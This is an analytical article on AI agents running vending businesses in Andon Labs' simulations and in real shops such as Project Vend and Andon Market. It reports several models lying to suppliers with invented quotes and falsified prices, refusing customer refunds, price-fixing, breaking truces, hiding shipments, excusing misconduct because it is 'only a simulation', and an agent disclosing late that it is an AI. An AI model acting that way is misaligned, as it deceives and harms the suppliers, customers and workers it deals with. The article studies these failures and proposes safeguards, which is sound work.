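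Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found none of the earlier deception of suppliers, but Opus 4.8 earned much less than Opus 4.7. It sent roughly thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers, including more than $9,000 for a "membership" in a single run, and accepted prices about twice as high as those Opus 4.7 negotiated.

Honesty may have cost Opus 4.8 money, but the model also had problems unrelated to honesty. It often left its machine mostly empty, and it rewrote the same strategy document about 100 times per run. It did much better when Andon Labs turned its reasoning effort down from "Max" to "High". At "Max", it wrote about five times as much reasoning and had to compress its history more than twice as often. Andon Labs suspects that it lost useful information each time, which would mean that part of the shortfall came from poor memory.

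Memory may not explain all of it, because Opus 4.8 still earned less than Opus 4.7 at the lower setting. Anthropic's assessment found Opus 4.8 somewhat less robust than Opus 4.7 in several agent settings, for example against prompt injection, where someone hides instructions in text the model reads. In a post that Backlist reproduces, Andon Labs' co-founder linked this weakness to the model's poor results against adversarial suppliers. Opus 4.8 could have kept most of that money without deceiving anyone if it had been more suspicious of other people's lies.

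OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is a better example of what an honest agent can earn. It beat Opus 4.7 in the Arena, the multiplayer version of the test, while citing real prices to suppliers and refunding customers who complained about faulty goods. Opus 4.7 received hundreds of similar refund requests and paid none. However, GPT-5.5 did take part in some price-fixing.

Deception didn't guarantee good results either. In Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 falsely told a supplier that a competing distributor had quoted a lower price. Fable 5 earned less than Opus 4.7 at every level of reasoning effort, and in the Arena it finished behind GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8.

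### Two scores that press reports confuse

In the Arena, several models run machines at the same location. They can email each other, trade and send money, but each model's score is its own balance. Competition tends to push prices down, so Arena balances aren't comparable with those from the single-player test.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 averaged $11,182 in the single-player test. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) gave this figure as the highest balance in a competition between Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and the Chinese model Kimi K3, but TechFeed reports the two tests separately. In the July Arena round, GPT-5.6 Sol came first with about $7,400, followed by Opus 5 with about $7,000 and Kimi K3 with about $3,200.

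The mistake matters because Opus 5 behaved worse than its rivals. According to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*, it invented competitors' quotes, broke 11 truces with other agents (GPT broke two and Kimi one), and paid customers a total of $8.54 in refunds over six Arena runs. Opus 5 came a close second, but readers of the trade press would conclude that these tactics won the competition.

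### Results since July

In September 2026, Andon Labs tested Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7, a model from Elon Musk's AI company. By then GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's larger model, led the single-player test with an average of $15,515. The table combines these results with the earlier ones. The Arena figures come from two rounds, so only figures from the same month are comparable.

| Model | Single-player average | Arena average | Reported conduct towards suppliers |
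|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | – | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $10,530 (September) | Lied, and kept goods it hadn't paid for |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | about $7,000 (July) | Invented rival quotes |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | – | Invented rival quotes |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | $7,930 (September) | Lied, and hid duplicate shipments |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 | about $7,400 (July) | No lies observed |
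| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $8,094 (September) | Invented rival quotes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $8,018 | – | Invented rival quotes |
| GPT-5.5 | $7,524 | – | Cited real prices |

The three models that were not observed lying to suppliers averaged about $10,900 in the single-player test, and the six that lied averaged about $10,700. The comparison is crude because the models differ in many other ways, and it leaves out Opus 4.8, which would lower the average for honest models. Still, it gives no sign that a model needs to lie to suppliers to score well, and the leading model didn't lie to them.

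Some of the September lies were elaborate. On day 200 of one run, Opus 5.5 multiplied the prices it had been paying by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that the results were roughly what its previous distributor had charged. It also said the distributor had supplied it for months, when it had been about three weeks. Its written reasoning includes the calculation of the false prices, so it hadn't simply misremembered them.

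In another run, Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for a can of soda. It asked its supplier to lower the price to $1.00, and the supplier refused. It then told a different supplier that it was already paying $1.00, and the new supplier matched the price.

### How much the lies were worth

The soda prices give a rough idea of what each skill contributes. GPT-5.1, which trusted too readily, paid $2.40 a can. Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 before it invented the quote and $1.00 afterwards. Three quarters of the $1.40 difference came from finding or negotiating an ordinary price. At most a quarter came from the invented quote, since the second supplier might have agreed to $1.00 if Opus 5.5 had simply asked. These proportions are only illustrative because the prices come from different models and suppliers.

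Andon Labs' general findings support the same conclusion. The best models keep using their tools at a steady rate throughout the year, and they get good prices "whether through persistent negotiation or by finding better suppliers," both of which an agent can do honestly.

A direct test would run one model under several sets of conditions:

1. The standard rules.
2. The standard rules, with an instruction never to state a false fact.
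3. Suppliers who have fixed prices and don't bargain, but who may still cheat or go out of business.
4. A fixed list of honest suppliers and their prices.

Comparing the first two would show how much deception earns. Comparing the second and third would show how much honest bargaining earns, provided the fixed prices match the suppliers' opening quotes in the standard game. The last comparison would show the value of predicting which suppliers to trust. GPT-6 Sol would be a good subject because it lies under the standard rules and a run costs only $104 in fees, compared with $810 for GPT-6 Astra. A hundred runs per condition would cost about $42,000 in total. Five runs wouldn't be enough, since Andon Labs gives a margin of about $2,100 either way for Opus 5's average.

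### The objection that bargaining is built into the score

Andon Labs states that "negotiation is key to success" in Vending-Bench 2. The designers created suppliers who start with high prices and lower them in response to emails, so an agent that bargains well will do better. The scores show that language models can bargain with simulated suppliers, but not how much a real vending business depends on bargaining, since the owner could buy soda from a warehouse that charges everyone the same price. Amazon's and Alibaba's ordering systems took the purchase price as given and still reduced inventory.

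Andon Labs replies that it based the added difficulties on its experience with real vending machines. That is a good reason to include dishonest suppliers, but the score also depends on how common they are and how far they will drop their prices. If the designers made half the suppliers dishonest when only one in fifty real suppliers is, they would greatly exaggerate the value of suspicion.

Simulated customers may be unrealistic in the opposite direction. A real customer who loses money in a vending machine may stop using it, warn colleagues or complain to the site's owner. If simulated sales depend mainly on the weather, the calendar and the price, an agent can ignore complaints and lose few sales. In its review of its year, Opus 4.6 listed "refund avoidance" as a successful strategy that had saved hundreds of dollars. It treated customers' complaints as unimportant, and the simulation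 may have rewarded it for using too simple a model of customers.

The instructions also matter, because they tell the agent that its score depends only on its bank balance. Many models recognise that they are in a simulation, and some use this as an excuse. Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a payment because "customers are part of the simulation anyway". In slides from a 2026 conference talk (AI Engineer, 2026), Andon Labs states that models behave differently in simulation and suggests either making the simulation more realistic or testing models in the real world. The lies therefore show that these models can deceive a supplier and sometimes will, but it is less clear how often they would deceive a real one.

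### Project Vend

Anthropic and Andon Labs had already tested a model in a real shop. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a small shop in the lunchroom of the company's San Francisco office, run by a version of Claude called Claudius. The programmer Willison's *Project Vend* lists some of Claudius's tools, including notes, web search and Slack for messaging customers. Claudius's instructions described much of the business as fixed constraints. For example, each slot held about ten products, and Claudius would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero.

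Anthropic reported after the first phase that Claudius was reasonably good at finding suppliers but lost money. Its customers were Anthropic employees, some of whom enjoyed testing its limits. They talked it into selling small cubes of tungsten, a very dense metal, at a substantial loss. For a time, it also claimed to be a human in a blue blazer.

Software that enforced a minimum price could have stopped Claudius from selling metal cubes at a loss. If a cube costs $50 and the software rejects any price below $55, the agent can't sell one for $40, whatever the customer says. A better model of people might have helped Claudius recognize that employees asking for discounts were having fun at its expense, but a minimum price is much simpler and works even if the agent misses the joke.

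In the second phase, which Anthropic reported in December 2025, the developers switched to newer versions of Claude and added customer records, stock-control tools and better search. They also added an AI chief executive called Seymour Cash and a merchandise agent called Clothius. The business expanded to New York and London, and Anthropic reports that weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared. According to MarketNews' *Project Vend*, procedures and price checks helped more than pressuring the agent.

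The customer records represent people only as database entries. Claudius could look up what someone had ordered without having a theory of why they wanted it. It's impossible to say how much the records helped, because Anthropic also changed the models, tools and procedures over the same period and says there was no clean break between the phases.

The Decoder reports that even with the new procedures, the shopkeeper was still open to manipulation and made legal errors. A related experiment at the offices of the *Wall Street Journal* went worse, although it also had a second AI agent as chief executive. Futurism reports that the shopkeeper started with $1,000 and ruined the business by ordering a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish. A price floor wouldn't prevent this, because the agent has to decide whether a purchase makes sense before it can sell anything. A spending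 limit would reduce the damage but would also block some unusual orders that customers wanted.

### Andon Market

Andon Labs gave an AI agent more responsibility for people when it opened Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco. It opened on 10 April 2026 under an agent called Luna, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, according to Shop Association's *AI Store Manager Makes Some Odd Choices*. Luna had $100,000 and the goal of making a profit. It designed the shop, chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with suppliers.

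Luna also wrote job advertisements, interviewed applicants by phone and hired two full-time workers. One worker said in Sources' *What happens when AI runs a store* that her interview had gone smoothly, but that she found it jarring that Luna revealed it was an AI only towards the end. It isn't clear whether Luna delayed on purpose or didn't realise that an applicant would want to know. In either case, Andon Labs could prevent late disclosure by requiring Luna to say it is an AI at the start of every call.

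Other mistakes had less to do with understanding people. Particle News' *AI Bot Luna Runs a San Francisco Store in Live Retail Experiment* reports that Luna failed to schedule a worker for one day. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* also mentions problems with schedules and large unnecessary orders. The shop had too many toilet seat covers and no window displays. A program can catch a gap in the schedule just by comparing the shifts with the opening hours.

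Luna later dismissed a worker, a decision that is much harder to reduce to a rule. A manager may need to judge why someone keeps arriving late, whether a warning would help and how the remaining staff will react, none of which can be learned from a record of late arrivals. One dismissal is too little evidence to tell whether Luna judged these things well.

### The work that people kept

Luna could not legally run a business by itself, because an AI can't sign a lease, employ people or hold a business permit. A person or company has to take on those obligations. Blooloop's *Andon Market* reports that Andon Labs signed the three-year lease before handing the shop to Luna. Fortune (2026) reports that the two workers are formally employees of Andon Labs, with guaranteed pay and full legal protection. The company's stated policy, at least for now, is that "no one's livelihood depends on an AI's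 judgment alone".

These arrangements let Luna treat several institutions as fixed. Luna doesn't have to persuade a landlord to accept an AI tenant, because the lease is already in place. It also doesn't have to predict how an unpaid worker would respond, because Andon Labs guarantees the wages. The experiment shows that Luna can recruit people on behalf of a company that applicants can hold responsible. Applicants might have reacted very differently if their contract had been with Luna alone.

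Staff also did the physical work and corrected some of Luna's decisions. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) describes attendants greeting customers and restocking shelves, and other reports mention that they received deliveries and took directions from Luna through Slack. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes a similar arrangement at seven real vending machines, where the agents made all the business decisions but could pay the company's staff to help with ordering and restocking.

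The clearest example of staff correcting an AI manager comes from the company's café in Stockholm. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, quotes Andon Labs' account of how the agent, Mona, ordered 120 eggs for a café with no stove. When the staff objected, Mona suggested using a high-speed oven, and they explained that the eggs would probably explode. Mona also bought 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes for sandwiches that needed fresh ones. The staff eventually put Mona's strangest purchases on a shelf they called the "Hall of Shame".

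### Poor models of people or poor records

The failures in the simulated and real shops had various causes. The last column of this table suggests a simple rule that could have prevented each one.

| What went wrong | Likely cause | Possible rule |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 paid a supplier that had closed | Misplaced trust | Pay only after the supplier confirms the order in writing |
| Opus 4.8 paid over $9,000 for a "membership" | Misplaced trust | Pay only for goods, up to a limit for new suppliers |
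| Claudius sold tungsten cubes at a loss | Giving in to customers | Never sell below cost |
| Luna told an applicant late that it was an AI | Poor judgement or concealment | Disclose this at the start of each call |
| Luna failed to schedule a worker | Poor record-keeping | Compare shifts with opening hours |
| Mona bought eggs it couldn't use | Missing facts about the kitchen | Compare orders with a list of equipment |

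The first four failures involved people, and a better intentional model might have prevented them. An agent that asked why a wholesaler wanted a $9,000 membership fee might have suspected fraud. But in each case a rule would probably have worked too, and would have been easier to check. The table somewhat favours rules, because the right rule is easy to think of after a failure. Someone who wanted to cheat Opus 4.8 could get around the limit on new suppliers by delivering honestly for a month and then asking for a large payment in advance.

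Rules are also better for preventing losses than for finding opportunities. No rule in the table would help an agent decide what a neighbourhood wants to buy, whom to hire or which supplier might agree to a better deal. Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, which appeared in December 2026, begins to test some of these skills with real customers. AI agents think of their own businesses and compete to make the largest real profit. Eight of the first businesses, including a service for same-day funeral programmes, had together made 11 sales and lost $1,142. New businesses often lose money at first, so these figures are weak evidence of how well the agents understand their customers.

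### Knowledge from before the task

Amazon's ordering policy learned about deliveries by training on orders. A language model is trained on text about haggling, fraud, job interviews and price-fixing long before it runs a shop. When Opus 5.5 invents a plausible quote, it is almost certainly using knowledge it already had. These cases are therefore good evidence that knowledge of people is useful to a planner running a shop, but poor evidence that the work would produce that knowledge in a planner that started without it.

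Opus 4.8 presumably had the same knowledge as Opus 4.7 of how a false quote works, but it seems not to have used it. Its restraint seemed aimed at avoiding bad consequences, such as penalties in the simulation, whereas the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 often gave ethical reasons. Restraint can also be limited to one kind of misconduct. Opus 5.5 considered and rejected collusion with its rivals about thirty times, yet it lied to suppliers and refused refunds.

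This prior knowledge is a problem for STEM AI and similar proposals. Developers who want an AI shopkeeper that knows little about people can't get one by giving a language model a simpler task or stricter instructions. They would have to train a different kind of system, perhaps one that trades only through structured offers, each with a price, quantity and delivery date. If this system earned as much as a language model restricted to the same offers, the language model's broader knowledge of people would have added little to that kind of trading.

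The comparison would need real suppliers, or at least records of real negotiations. The suppliers in Vending-Bench 2 are software, so a system trained on them might learn to exploit that software while learning almost nothing about people.
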